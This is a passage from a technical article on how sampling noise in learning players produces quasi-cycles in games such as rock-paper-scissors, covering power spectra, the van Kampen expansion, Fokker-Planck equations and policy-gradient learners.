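| 108 | 0.41 | 0.00 |

After a quarter of a turn, Alice is back to playing each move one third of the time, but Bob is playing more paper and less scissors. This pushes Alice away from rock, so half a turn after the error she plays too little of it. Bob then plays too little paper, and Alice again plays too much rock, with 41% of the original displacement.

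### The variance of the fluctuations

Let $C=\langle\zeta\zeta^T\rangle$ be the covariance matrix of the fluctuations. The new error φ(τ) is uncorrelated with ζ(τ), which depends only on earlier errors. Multiplying the equation for ζ(τ+1) by its own transpose and averaging therefore leaves no cross terms:

$$C(\tau+1) = J\,C(\tau)\,J^T + D$$

In the long run, the covariance stops changing and satisfies

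$$C = J\,C\,J^T + D$$

This is a discrete Lyapunov equation, in which the variance lost in each update, as old displacements shrink, equals the variance that new errors add. It is linear in the entries of C and has a unique solution whenever the fixed point is stable. *Intrinsic noise and two-dimensional maps* (Parra-Rojas, Challenger and colleagues, 2014) solves it with the eigenvectors of J. In those coordinates, each entry of C is the matching entry of D divided by $1-\rho_i\rho_j$, where $\rho_i$ and $\rho_j$ are two of the eigenvalues. For a complex eigenvalue and its conjugate, the divisor is $1-r^2$, so the variance becomes large as r approaches one.

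The solution for rock-paper-scissors is simple because J shrinks every displacement of the pair by the same factor r, whatever its direction. It follows that $JDJ^T=r^2D$, and the solution is $C=D/(1-r^2)$. Dividing by N converts this into the variance of an actual probability:

$$\text{variance of one action's probability} = \frac{2\beta^2/27}{N\left[1-(1-\lambda)^2-\beta^2/3\right]}$$

At β = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the numerator is 0.000741 and the bracket is 0.01657, so the variance is 0.0447/N and the standard deviation is $0.211/\sqrt N$. The standard deviation is 7.8 times the typical effect of a single batch because disturbances last long enough to build up.

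| Batch size N | Standard deviation of Alice's probability of rock |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21 percentage points |
| 10 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 |

The first row should be read with caution, because a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 33% and a standard deviation of 21 percentage points has about 6% of its weight below zero, and a probability can't be negative. With N = 10, zero is five standard deviations below the mean, so this problem practically disappears.

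We can also estimate one of the dropped terms. When Bob's play is uneven, the variance of rock's payoff is $y_P+y_S-(y_S-y_P)^2$, which is on average smaller than the 2/3 assumed in D. Using the variance just calculated, we estimate an average shortfall of about 20% at N = 1 and 2% at N = 10. The approximation should therefore be good at N = 10 and questionable at N = 1, although it does better in later simulations than this estimate suggests.

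### Correlations between the players

The matrix C also contains the covariances between Alice's probabilities and Bob's at the same moment, which are all zero in this game. The players still depend on each other, but their probabilities are correlated only across a delay. Multiplying C by $J^k$ gives the covariances between play now and play k updates later. Alice's probability of rock has a correlation of $r^k\cos k\theta$ with its own later value, and of $\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}r^k\sin k\theta$ with Bob's later probability of paper. The second correlation reaches 0.70 after about 25 updates, close to a quarter of the period.

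Over a long record, Alice's own probabilities rotate in each direction equally often, because sampling error excites two patterns equally. In one, the players have the same displacement and both go from rock to paper to scissors. In the other, they have opposite displacements and both go from rock to scissors to paper. A consistent direction appears only in how Bob's moves follow Alice's.

Covariances between players can also affect payoffs. In matching pennies, if x and y are the amounts by which the two players' probabilities of heads exceed one half, the first player's expected payoff is 4xy. Its long-run average is therefore four times the covariance of x and y. *Effects of noise on convergent game learning dynamics* calculates this average from the Lyapunov equation for players with different learning rates. The fluctuations can give one of them a positive average payoff even when deterministic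 learning would settle at the equilibrium, where both players' expected payoffs are zero.

### The power spectrum

The variance gives the size of the fluctuations but not their rhythm. For that we need the Fourier transform, which splits a record into oscillations of different frequencies:

$$\hat\zeta(\omega) = \sum_\tau \zeta(\tau)\,e^{-i\omega\tau}$$

The frequency ω is in radians per update, so an oscillation with frequency ω has a period of 2π/ω updates. Moving a record forward by one update multiplies its transform by $e^{i\omega}$. In a long record, the equation for ζ therefore becomes

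$$e^{i\omega}\,\hat\zeta = J\hat\zeta + \hat\varphi, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \hat\zeta = M^{-1}\hat\varphi \quad\text{with}\quad M = e^{i\omega}I - J$$

Sampling errors in different batches are independent, so the noise is equally strong at every frequency. In a record of L updates, the average of $\hat\varphi\hat\varphi^\dagger$ is LD, where † means transposing a matrix and taking complex conjugates. Dividing by L gives the matrix of power spectra:

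$$P(\omega) = M^{-1}\,D\,(M^\dagger)^{-1}$$

The diagonal entries are the spectra of the individual probabilities. The formula depends only on J and D, which we can calculate from β, λ and the payoffs, so it has no parameters to fit.

### What determines the peak

D is the same at every frequency, so any peak must come from M, and in particular from frequencies at which $e^{i\omega}$ is close to an eigenvalue of J. For an eigenvalue $re^{i\theta}$, the noise power is multiplied by

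$$\frac{1}{|e^{i\omega}-re^{i\theta}|^2} = \frac{1}{(1-r)^2+4r\sin^2\frac{\omega-\theta}{2}}$$

As ω increases, $e^{i\omega}$ moves around the unit circle in the complex plane, while the eigenvalue stays at one point just inside the circle. The amplification is one over the squared distance between them. It is largest when the two are at the same angle, so the peak is at ω = θ and its height is proportional to $1/(1-r)^2$. The amplification falls to half its maximum when ω is about 1 − r from θ on either side, so the peak's width at half maximum is about 2(1 − r).

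The angle of the eigenvalue sets the peak's frequency, and the modulus r sets its width and affects its height. If 1 − r halves, the peak becomes half as wide and four times as high, and the variance roughly doubles. The height also depends on D and, in general, on the eigenvectors of J, because some errors excite the oscillation more than others. In rock-paper-scissors the eigenvectors make no difference because J shrinks all displacements equally.

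The spectrum of one action's probability in rock-paper-scissors, multiplied by N, has one term for each eigenvalue in the pair:

$$P(\omega) = \frac{\beta^2}{27}\left[\frac{1}{(1-r)^2+4r\sin^2\frac{\omega-\theta}{2}}+\frac{1}{(1-r)^2+4r\sin^2\frac{\omega+\theta}{2}}\right]$$

The noise itself has a power of 0.00074 at all frequencies when β = 0.1. With λ = 0.01, the players' responses turn this into the following spectrum:

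| Period in updates | Power | Power relative to the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (ω = 0) | 0.22 | 291 |
| 216 | 0.46 | 615 |
| 108 | 5.4 | 7,264 |
| 54 | 0.12 | 162 |
| 10 | 0.0020 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.00019 | 0.25 |

This is the resonant amplification that McKane and Newman described in predator-prey models. Fluctuations in play are 25 times as strong at a period of 108 updates as at zero frequency. Very fast fluctuations are weaker than the noise, because attractions average over many batches.

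The exact maximum of the spectrum is within 0.01% of θ. Parra-Rojas and colleagues also give a refined estimate of the peak's position, $\cos\omega=\frac{1+r^2}{2r}\cos\theta$, which minimises the denominator that the two terms share. In this game the refined estimate, 0.0577, is slightly worse than the simple one, 0.0582, because it leaves out a numerator that also varies with frequency.

### How regular the cycles are

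A common measure of regularity is the quality factor, the frequency of the peak divided by its width at half height. Higher values mean more regular oscillations. *Endogenous Quasicycles and Stochastic Coherence in a Closed Endemic Model* (2010) uses it for epidemics. In rock-paper-scissors at λ = 0.01, it is 0.0583/0.0166, or about 3.5, which is fairly low. The peak is above half its height for periods from 94 to 126 updates, so individual cycles should vary a good deal in length. In *Oscillations in two-stage contagion on networks*, Muñoz, Nuño and colleagues (2026) calculated quality factors from 2.8 to 63 for waves of adoption in a population. The waves were most regular when people rarely adopted spontaneously.

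*The roles of direct and environmental transmission in stochastic avian flu epidemic* (2017) describes quasi-cycles in another way. Near a stable equilibrium, its model behaves approximately like a steady rotation multiplied by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, a random quantity that keeps returning towards its average while noise disturbs it. The rotation produces the regular cycle, and the random factor makes the swings vary in size and timing. For Alice and Bob, the influence of past swings falls to 37% after about 120 updates, only slightly more than one cycle, so a large swing is weak evidence that the next one will be large.

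Forgetting has a strong effect on both the regularity and the size of the cycles. The next table keeps β at 0.1:

| Memory loss λ | Quality factor | Standard deviation times √N |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 8.7 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 3.5 | 0.21 |
| 0.02 | 1.6 | 0.14 |
| 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.09 |

The period stays between 106 and 109 updates in every row. It depends mainly on the response sensitivity β. Doubling β to 0.2 while keeping λ at 0.01 halves the period to 54 updates. It also triples the standard deviation, to $0.67/\sqrt N$, because each error has twice the effect on play and disturbances fade more slowly.

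As λ falls towards the stability threshold, r approaches one and the predicted variance grows without limit. Probabilities lie between zero and one, so their variance is bounded, and the approximation must fail before λ reaches the threshold.

### When there is no peak

The spectrum can lack a peak at a nonzero frequency even when the eigenvalues are complex. With strong forgetting, its two terms widen and merge into a single hump at zero frequency. For small β, this happens when λ is greater than about β. At β = 0.1, the exact limit on λ is 0.108, at which 7% of a disturbance is left after a quarter of a turn. Above this limit, sampling error still causes fluctuations, but their spectrum no longer shows a cycle.

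Some games have no rotation. Realpe-Gomez and colleagues studied the Hawk-Dove game, in which each player does best by choosing the opposite of the other's action. At equal probabilities its eigenvalues are 1 − λ ± β/4, which are real, so a displacement fades or grows without turning. In the stable case with moderate forgetting, the spectrum is highest at zero frequency. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma also has real eigenvalues at its symmetric fixed point. Play in these games wanders around the fixed point without a characteristic period.

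However, real eigenvalues don't always rule out a peak. *System size expansion using Feynman rules and diagrams* (2014) describes noise-induced oscillations in a system whose Jacobian has only real eigenvalues. This can happen when the eigenvectors, unlike those in the Hawk-Dove game, are not at right angles. It is therefore safest to calculate the whole power spectrum, not just the eigenvalues.

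### What the batch size changes

Neither J nor D contains N, so the theory predicts that spectra from different batch sizes will fall on the same curve once each is multiplied by N, as Galla plots them in his 2011 paper. Going from batches of 10 to batches of 1,000 makes the swings ten times smaller but leaves their period in updates and their quality factor unchanged. The quality factor in Muñoz and colleagues' contagion model likewise doesn't depend on the number of people.

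The cycle's period in rounds grows with N, because each update takes N rounds. It is 108 rounds at N = 1, about 1,080 at N = 10 and about 10,800 at N = 100. An experimenter who compares batch sizes by counting rounds will see slower cycles with larger batches, even though the players' dynamics per update are the same.

The independence from N holds only at this order of the expansion. Terms of order 1/N contain squares and products of the displacements, which can move the peak or change its shape. *System size expansion using Feynman rules and diagrams* derives such corrections to the power spectrum, which make the oscillations depend on system size.

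The expansion also applies away from fixed points. Galla notes that the equation for ζ holds along any deterministic trajectory if J and D can vary with time. Parra-Rojas and colleagues used this in a predator-prey map to calculate fluctuations around a seven-step cycle. When the deterministic system moved around a closed ring without ever exactly repeating, they found no stationary variance. Nothing pulls the system back after noise moves it forwards or backwards along the ring, so the uncertainty about its position keeps growing.

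### The continuous-time version

For small β and λ, one can replace the equation for ζ with a differential equation. Write J = I + K, so that K contains only the changes made in one update. Substituting this into the Lyapunov equation gives

$$KC + CK^T + KCK^T + D = 0$$

The continuous-time version lacks the third term. Without it, the equation for rock-paper-scissors gives a variance of $\beta^2/(27\lambda N)$, so the standard deviation is $0.192/\sqrt N$ at β = 0.1 and λ = 0.01. This is 9% below the map's value of $0.211/\sqrt N$. The missing term includes a slight outward push that arises because the players move in straight steps, and this push partly offsets forgetting. The gap widens at lower λ. At λ = 0.005, the continuous-time equation gives $0.27/\sqrt N$ and the map gives $0.33/\sqrt N$.

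The predicted frequencies differ too. Parra-Rojas and colleagues point out that the imaginary part of the eigenvalue sets the peak frequency in continuous time, whereas the eigenvalue's angle mainly sets it in a map. With the parameters used here, the two periods are 108.8 and 107.9 updates, which would be hard to tell apart in practice.

With faster learning the difference becomes large. If β = 1 and the players remember only the latest batch (λ = 1), the eigenvalues of the map are purely imaginary, with an angle of 90 degrees. The period is then exactly four updates, whereas the imaginary part alone would suggest 10.9. Over those four updates, Alice's extra rock leads to extra paper from Bob, then less rock from Alice, then less paper from Bob, and then extra rock from Alice again.

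## From finite populations to the Fokker-Planck equation for learners

Van Kampen devised his expansion for systems that change through individual random events, such as the birth of an animal or a reaction between two molecules. A population of players who copy one another also changes this way. This example shows where the noise in these theories comes from, and a similar calculation gives a Fokker-Planck equation for Alice and Bob that isn't restricted to small displacements from the fixed point.

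### Players who copy one another

Suppose each of M players uses one of two actions, and n of them use action 1. From time to time a player looks at a randomly chosen other player and may switch to that player's action. Nicole, Sollich and Galla (2016), in *Stochastic evolution in populations of ideas*, use a simple rule in which the probability of switching is ½ plus β/2 times the difference between the two actions' average payoffs. Write x = n/M, and let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the average payoffs. If each player makes one comparison per unit of time on average, n rises by one at rate $T_+$ and falls by one at rate $T_-$, where

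$$T_\pm(n) = M\,x(1-x)\,\tfrac12\big[1\pm\beta(\pi_1-\pi_2)\big]$$

The master equation tracks the probability P(n, t) that exactly n players use action 1 at time t:

$$\frac{dP(n)}{dt} = T_+(n-1)P(n-1) + T_-(n+1)P(n+1) - \big[T_+(n)+T_-(n)\big]P(n)$$

The first two terms are the probability that flows into state n from its neighbours, and the last is the probability that flows out. This equation is exact, but it is a set of M + 1 coupled equations, one for each possible n. With three actions and 12,000 players, there would be about 72 million equations.

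Van Kampen's method is to split n into a deterministic part and a fluctuation:

$$n = M\,x(t) + \sqrt M\,\xi$$

A change of one in n is a change of only $1/\sqrt M$ in ξ, so for large M we can replace P(n ± 1) with a Taylor series in ξ. The largest terms are proportional to $\sqrt M$, and they cancel only if

$$\dot x = \frac{T_+-T_-}{M} = \beta\,x(1-x)(\pi_1-\pi_2)$$

This is the replicator equation for two actions. The terms of the next size, which don't contain M, give an equation for the probability density Π(ξ, t) of the fluctuation:

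$$\frac{\partial\Pi}{\partial t} = -K\,\frac{\partial}{\partial\xi}(\xi\,\Pi) + \frac{D}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2\Pi}{\partial\xi^2}$$

Here K is the derivative of $\dot x$ with respect to x, which plays the same role as the matrix K in the previous section, and D is $(T_++T_-)/M$, or x(1 − x) for this rule. This is a linear Fokker-Planck equation. At a stable fixed point K is negative, so the first term pulls the distribution towards ξ = 0 while the second spreads it out. The two effects balance when the variance of ξ is D/(2|K|).

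The Langevin equation $\dot\xi = K\xi+\eta(t)$ describes the same process one trajectory at a time, where η is Gaussian noise of strength D, independent from moment to moment. The Fokker-Planck equation describes how a large collection of such trajectories spreads.

The deterministic equation depends on the difference between the two rates, and the noise depends on their sum. Two populations can therefore have the same replicator equation but very different fluctuations.

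Suppose a player earns 1 for choosing differently from the opponent and 0 for choosing the same. At the fixed point, half the players use each action, K = −β/2 and D = 1/4, so the variance of x is 1/(4βM). With β = 0.1 and 10,000 players, the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points. If every player instead chose by tossing a coin, the standard deviation would be 0.5 percentage points. The fluctuations are larger with learning because payoffs correct an imbalance only weakly when β is small.

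This population can't cycle because its state is a single fraction, and cycles need at least two independent quantities. With two or more, K and D become matrices, and the power spectrum is the one from the previous section with $M=e^{i\omega}I-J$ replaced by $i\omega I-K$.

### Predators, cooperators and fishers

The model of McKane and Newman has two such quantities, the numbers of predators and prey. Each of M sites holds one predator, one prey animal or nothing. Predators die, prey reproduce into empty sites, and a predator that meets prey can eat it, sometimes producing a new predator. The deterministic equations have a stable fixed point with both species present. (The preprint's list of event rates swaps the rates for predation with and without a birth, but its later formulas have them the right way round.)

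Using those formulas and their parameter values, we find that predators occupy 41% of the sites and prey 10%, and that small displacements fade while oscillating with a period of about 21 time units. The predator spectrum peaks near a period of 22, where it is about 14 times its value at zero frequency. For 3,200 sites, the mean number of prey is 320 and the standard deviation is 48. McKane and Newman compared the predicted spectrum with the average from 500 simulated runs and found excellent agreement. They credit Bartlett with similar equations nearly fifty years earlier, but he hadn't noticed the resonance. According to *Beyond Diagonal Noise*, later work extended the theory to populations spread over space and to several interacting species.

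*Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (Bladon, Galla and McKane, 2010) applies the expansion to a population that plays a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Each player always cooperates, always defects, or plays tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Tit-for-tat does well against defectors once it is common enough, but its payoff is reduced slightly because it has to remember the last move. Unconditional cooperators avoid this reduction, so they can then replace tit-for-tat, and defectors can exploit the cooperators.

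Copying is sometimes inaccurate, so a player may end up with a strategy other than the one it copied. In the deterministic limit this leads to equations of the replicator-mutator type, whose standard form is

$$\dot x_i = \sum_j x_j f_j\,q_{ji} - x_i\,\bar f$$

where $f_j$ is the fitness of strategy j, $\bar f$ is the average fitness, and $q_{ji}$ is the probability that a copy of j turns out as i. Mutation has a similar effect to Alice's forgetting, since it keeps reintroducing rare strategies. With a tit-for-tat cost of 0.8, the fixed point with all three strategies present is stable once the probability of each type of miscopying exceeds about 0.0016. Below about 0.005 there is a second stable point where nearly everyone defects.

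Bladon and colleagues ran about 10,000 simulations of 12,000 players with a miscopying probability of 0.01. They used Gillespie's algorithm, which generates the events of a master equation one at a time with the correct probabilities. The simulated spectra agreed almost perfectly with the theory and peaked at an angular frequency of about 0.05, or a period of roughly 126 time units. For some parameters, they expect the swings to be as large as the average strategy frequencies even in populations of around 10,000. Someone who watched such a population for much less than one period might mistake a temporary rise in cooperation for a lasting one.

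They also compared four rules for who copies whom. Under the Fermi process, in which the probability of copying is an S-shaped function of the fitness difference, the cycles were faster and the fixed point was closer to losing stability. So predicting the period requires knowing how players imitate success, not just that they do.

*Resonant Amplification of Demographic Noise in Stochastic Common-Pool Resource Dynamics* (Caruso, Menegazzo and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a model of people who harvest a shared resource and switch between moderate and excessive harvesting. The deterministic equations have no periodic orbits around the equilibrium, yet the simulations cycled, and their average frequency over 100 runs agreed with the linear noise approximation. The number of harvesters and the number of resource units set separate noise strengths, and the ratio between them shifts the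 peak frequency, whereas in rock-paper-scissors the eigenvalue almost completely determines the peak.

Caruso and colleagues also compared their model with national records of fish landings, where the evidence for cycles is much weaker. In 162 of these series, the strongest frequency was the lowest the data could resolve, one cycle in 63 years, which is hard to tell apart from a slow trend. In the other 11, it was only two cycles over the whole record.

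### A population of ideas

Nicole and colleagues use the copying process to model a single mind, following Börgers and Sarin, who described a decision maker as having several possible ways of behaving in mind. Suppose Alice's mind holds M ideas, each of which is to play rock, paper or scissors. She plays by drawing one at random, so the mix of ideas is her mixed strategy. To learn, she draws two ideas from her own mind and one from Bob's, and works out the payoff each of hers would have earned against his. Her second idea then becomes a copy of her first with a probability that rises with the first's payoff minus the second's.

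With infinitely many ideas, this gives the replicator equation. To include forgetting, Nicole and colleagues replace an idea's average payoff with a modified fitness:

$$f_k = \sum_j a_{kj}y_j - \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\ln x_k$$

The second term favours rare ideas, and the deterministic limit becomes the Sato-Crutchfield equations. In the preprint's rates for two ideas, the fraction inside the logarithm is upside down, which would favour common ideas instead. The copying probabilities stay between zero and one only if λ is below roughly 1/ln M, or about 0.14 for a thousand ideas.

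Alice with a population of ideas and Alice with sampled attractions therefore share a deterministic limit, but their noise differs. In the population of ideas, the variance added to the probability of rock per unit of time is x(1 − x)/M. When Alice learns from samples, the variance per update at the centre of rock-paper-scissors is $2\beta^2/(27N)$. Setting the two equal at x = 1/3 gives

$$M = \frac{3N}{\beta^2}$$

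At β = 0.1, a batch of ten is equivalent to a mind with 3,000 ideas. The covariances between actions also match, so both models predict the same quasi-cycles to leading order.

The population of ideas and the sampling model produce different amounts of noise away from the centre. Suppose Alice's probability of rock has fallen to 1%, she plays paper and scissors equally often, and Bob still plays each move one third of the time. The variance added to her probability of rock is then about 22 times as large in the population of ideas as in the sampling model with the same parameters. This is because a copying event changes x by 1/M however rare the idea is, whereas a sampling error changes the probability of an action in proportion to that probability.

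As a result, ideas can go extinct. Once Alice's last rock idea is gone, it can't be copied, and the term that favours rare ideas can't restore it. Mutation would bring it back, but this model has none. If Alice instead learns from samples with the logit rule, she can always return to rock, because the rule never gives an action zero probability. The population of ideas is a reasonable stand-in for the original model near the fixed point, but its extinctions come from the copying process, so we shouldn't expect them in logit learners.

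### The full equation for Alice and Bob

For Alice and Bob themselves there is no need to invent a population, because we know the mean and covariance of each update. Let z be the list of all their attractions. In one update, z changes by a random amount with mean m(z) and covariance V(z). Take any smooth function h(z) and expand its expected change to second order:

$$\langle\Delta h\rangle \approx \sum_a m_a\frac{\partial h}{\partial z_a} + \frac12\sum_{a,b}\big(V_{ab}+m_am_b\big)\frac{\partial^2h}{\partial z_a\partial z_b}$$

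The product $m_am_b$ would be present even with an infinite batch, so it isn't due to chance. If we treated it as noise, the equation would spread out even deterministic trajectories. It belongs in the drift, the average direction of motion, where it corrects for players moving in straight steps. In rock-paper-scissors, this correction is the slight outward push that produces the stability threshold of about β²/6. We drop it because it is small when β and λ are small.

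Now average over the probability density p(z, t) and integrate by parts to move the derivatives from h to p. The result must hold for every choice of h, so

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial t} = -\sum_a\frac{\partial}{\partial z_a}(m_a\,p) + \frac12\sum_{a,b}\frac{\partial^2}{\partial z_a\partial z_b}(V_{ab}\,p)$$

This is the full Fokker-Planck equation, with time measured in updates. For Alice's attractions the ingredients are

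$$m_k = \sum_j a_{kj}y_j - \lambda A_k, \qquad V_{kl} = \frac1N\,G_{kl}(y)$$

where $G_{kl}$ is the covariance of a single round's payoffs for actions k and l, as calculated in the previous section. Bob's are the same with the roles reversed, and the covariances between his attractions and hers are zero. The corresponding Langevin equation is

$$dA_k = \Big(\sum_j a_{kj}y_j-\lambda A_k\Big)dt + \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_l\big(\sqrt{G(y)}\big)_{kl}\,dW_l$$

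where each $W_l$ is a Wiener process, the continuous-time version of a random walk, and $\sqrt G$ is the matrix square root of G.

In the full equation, the drift follows the true learning rule and the noise depends on the current strategies. If Bob almost always plays rock, for example, Alice's samples contain little error and G is close to zero. Linearising replaces m with the Jacobian times the displacement from the fixed point and holds V at its fixed-point value, which makes the long-run distribution Gaussian. Bladon and colleagues draw the same distinction for populations. Their expansion gives noise of constant strength, whereas the alternative they mention, the Kramers-Moyal expansion, gives noise that varies with the state.

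The full equation also avoids the negative probabilities that the linear theory allowed at N = 1, because the logit rule turns attractions of any value into probabilities between zero and one. The equation can also describe games with more than one stable fixed point, including the jumps between them, which a Gaussian around one fixed point cannot describe.

Near a single fixed point, though, keeping the nonlinear terms doesn't guarantee more accurate results. These terms shift averages by an amount of order β/N, in suitable units. The straight-step correction that we dropped is of order β, which is at least as large, so corrections to the linear theory at small β have to include it.

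The full equation is also much harder to solve. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2025), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that stochastic differential equations in evolutionary game theory become intractable as the number of strategies or states grows. Two players with 50 actions each have 98 independent probabilities between them, and a grid with ten points per probability would need $10^{98}$ cells. The linearised version needs only 98-by-98 matrices. Rudd-Jones et al. also object that population models don't correspond to the updates of individual learners and leave out features such as neural networks. The objection about individual updates doesn't apply to the equation above, since its drift and noise come directly from Alice's own update rule. But that rule is far simpler than the algorithms they have in mind.

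### Why a small β can replace a large batch

The Langevin equation has three parameters, β, λ and N, but only two combinations of them matter. Define scaled attractions $Q_k=\beta A_k$, which are what the logit rule actually uses, and measure time as s = βt. The drift in the new time is the expected payoff minus (λ/β)Q. The noise variance per update is $\beta^2G/N$, and one unit of s contains 1/β updates, so the variance per unit of s is $\beta G/N$. This gives

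$$dQ_k = \Big(\sum_j a_{kj}y_j-\frac{\lambda}{\beta}Q_k\Big)ds + \sqrt{\frac{\beta}{N}}\sum_l\big(\sqrt{G(y)}\big)_{kl}\,dW_l$$

The ratio λ/β determines the deterministic motion, and β/N determines the strength of the noise. In the corresponding Fokker-Planck equation, β/N multiplies the second-derivative term:

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial s} = -\sum_k\frac{\partial}{\partial Q_k}\Big[\Big(\sum_j a_{kj}y_j-\frac{\lambda}{\beta}Q_k\Big)p\Big] + \frac{\beta}{2N}\sum_{k,l}\frac{\partial^2}{\partial Q_k\partial Q_l}(G_{kl}\,p) + \text{Bob's terms}$$

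Reducing β tenfold with λ/β fixed therefore has the same effect on the noise as making the batch ten times larger. A player who updates after every round with a low sensitivity needs many rounds to change behaviour noticeably, and the sampling errors partly cancel over those rounds, as they do within a large batch.

The continuous-time variance for rock-paper-scissors, $\beta^2/(27\lambda N)$, confirms this, because it is proportional to β/N when λ/β is fixed. With N = 1 and λ/β = 0.1, the standard deviation of each probability falls from 19 percentage points at β = 0.1 to 6.1 at β = 0.01 and 1.9 at β = 0.001. Deterministic equations can therefore describe players who update after every round well, as long as they learn slowly enough.

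We can test how far the equivalence holds by using the exact formulas for the map, with λ/β fixed at 0.1 and β/N fixed at 0.01. The Fokker-Planck equation, linearised at the fixed point, predicts a period of 1,088 rounds and a standard deviation of 6.1 percentage points in every row.

| β | λ | N | Rounds per cycle | Standard deviation of Alice's probability of rock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 1 | 1,087 | 6.1 percentage points |
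| 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 | 1,079 | 6.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 30 | 1,067 | 8.7 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 100 | None | Fixed point unstable |

Round for round, Alice and Bob with batches of ten are nearly indistinguishable from slower learners who update every round. Memory has a half-life of about 690 rounds in both cases. At β = 1 the equivalence fails completely, because the players overshoot however large the batch is.

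The equivalence also requires λ to fall together with β. If β falls alone, forgetting becomes stronger relative to learning, and the spectral peak disappears once λ exceeds roughly β. An experimenter who found people insensitive to payoffs would therefore also need to estimate their memory loss before predicting small, regular cycles.

### Policy gradient

Taking the mean and covariance of one update and writing down a diffusion also works for other learning algorithms. Geng, Barfuss and Chen use this method for Q-learners on a network in *Emergent Fast-Slow Dynamics in Multi-Agent Q-Learning for Networked Stochastic Games*. It can also describe a large population of learners, where p is the share of learners in each state instead of the uncertainty about a single pair. Hu, Leung and colleagues (2020) derive one partial differential equation for such a population from a master equation in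 *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games*.

*The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) applies the recipe to policy gradient, a family of algorithms that adjust a learner's choice probabilities in the direction that raises its expected reward. Each agent has a preference score for cooperating and one for defecting, and a logit rule turns them into a probability x of cooperating. After an episode of play, the agent adjusts its scores for the actions it took, by an amount proportional to the reward that followed and to a learning rate α, and the scores do not decay through forgetting.

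They approximate the change in the scores by a diffusion and then convert it to an equation for x:

$$dx = \big[2\alpha x^2(1-x)^2\,\Delta G + 2x(1-x)(1-2x)\,\Sigma\big]dt + 2x(1-x)\sqrt{\Sigma}\,dW$$

Here ΔG is the difference in expected reward between cooperating and defecting, summed over the episode, and Σ is the variance of one update to the cooperation score. The first term in the drift is ordinary learning. The second comes from Itô's lemma, the rule for changing variables in an equation with noise.

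A simple example shows where the extra drift comes from. If an agent cooperates 10% of the time, its cooperation score minus its defection score is −2.2. Suppose chance raises or lowers this difference by one with equal probability. The probability of cooperation becomes 23.2% or 3.9%, which average 13.6%, so cooperation rises on average even though the average difference in scores stays the same. The logit curve bends upwards at low probabilities and downwards at high ones, so noise pushes the average probability towards one half from either side. Moderate strategies still don't become more common in the long run, because noise spreads the score differences out and more and more agents end up far along the curve's flat ends, where they nearly always cooperate or nearly always defect.

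Alice's probabilities have a drift of the same kind, of order β²/N per update. The linear noise approximation omits this drift because it keeps only terms up to order $1/\sqrt N$. In rock-paper-scissors, the drift vanishes at the centre anyway, by symmetry.

Alice's errors come only from Bob's moves, but a policy-gradient agent's own random choices add noise even when every reward is certain, because it reinforces whichever action it happened to take. Adding a constant to all payoffs changes this noise but not the average update, so here too the deterministic equation doesn't determine the fluctuations. The learning rate α acts much as β does for Alice. The drift from learning is proportional to α and the noise variance to α², so slow learners are again close to deterministic.

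Linearising around a stable fixed point wouldn't work for every policy-gradient problem. In *The evolutionary dynamics of soft-max policy gradient in multi-agent settings*, Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues (2025) proved that when several soft-max policy-gradient learners play one another, their average dynamics preserve the volume of any set of starting points. The learners therefore can't converge if the only equilibrium uses every action, as in rock-paper-scissors, and without forgetting, nothing damps their cycles.

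Russell and colleagues instead solve the full Fokker-Planck equation numerically for a population of agents that play the prisoner's dilemma. The equation's coefficients depend on the population's current distribution of strategies, because that distribution determines whom an agent is likely to meet. Under one of their rules for choosing partners, called Out-for-Tat, two agents stay together only if both cooperate, and otherwise the focal agent gets a new partner. With two rounds per episode,

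$$\Delta G = b\,\mathrm{Var}(x) - 2c$$

where b is what an agent earns from its partner's cooperation, c is the gain from defecting in a single round, and Var(x) is the variance of cooperation probabilities across the population. Learning favours cooperation only if agents differ enough for it to pay to keep a good partner. If they always stay with their partner or always switch, the variance term disappears and defection takes over.

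They tested the equation with b = 3, c = 0.1 and α = 0.01 by running 30 simulations of 1,000 agents over five million episodes, or about 5,000 updates per agent. In their plots, the predicted distribution closely follows the simulated one for all four partner rules they tried. Under Out-for-Tat, and under a reversed rule that keeps pairs together only if both defect, the population split into one cluster of cooperators and one of defectors.

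The starting distribution in this test had a variance of 0.05, less than the 0.067 needed for ΔG to be positive. Ordinary learning would therefore have favoured defection at first, and noise probably helped produce the spread that later supported cooperation. Another of their experiments supports this. Every agent started with a 50% chance of cooperating, so the variance was zero. Raising the learning rate was enough to produce a cooperating cluster, because noisier updates made the agents differ sooner. But the Fokker-Planck equation assumes that each update is small, so it became less accurate at higher learning rates.

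The practice of describing each update by its first two moments comes partly from *The Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Softmax Policy Gradient in Games* (Leung, Hu and Leung, 2024). Russell and colleagues build on that paper and report that it analysed the random effects of exploration in symmetric two-player games and showed stochastic stability when a learner plays against itself. Partner selection adds a feedback, because random updates now change whom agents meet as well as what they do.

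## Simulation tests of the predicted cycles, down to a batch of one

The most direct test of the expansion is to simulate Alice and Bob with sampled moves and compare the spectrum of their play with the predicted one. The simulated players follow the learning rule that the theory assumes, so the test doesn't depend on whether people learn this way. It checks whether the terms that the linear noise approximation drops are small enough to ignore, and how large a batch must be before they are. The table lists the main tests of the batch rule.

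| Game and source | β | λ | Batch sizes | Runs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot prisoner's dilemma (Galla's 2009 paper) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10, 100, 1,000 | Not stated | Near perfect |
| Rock-paper-scissors (Galla's 2009 paper) | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1, 2, 3, 10 | Not stated | Excellent even for small batches |
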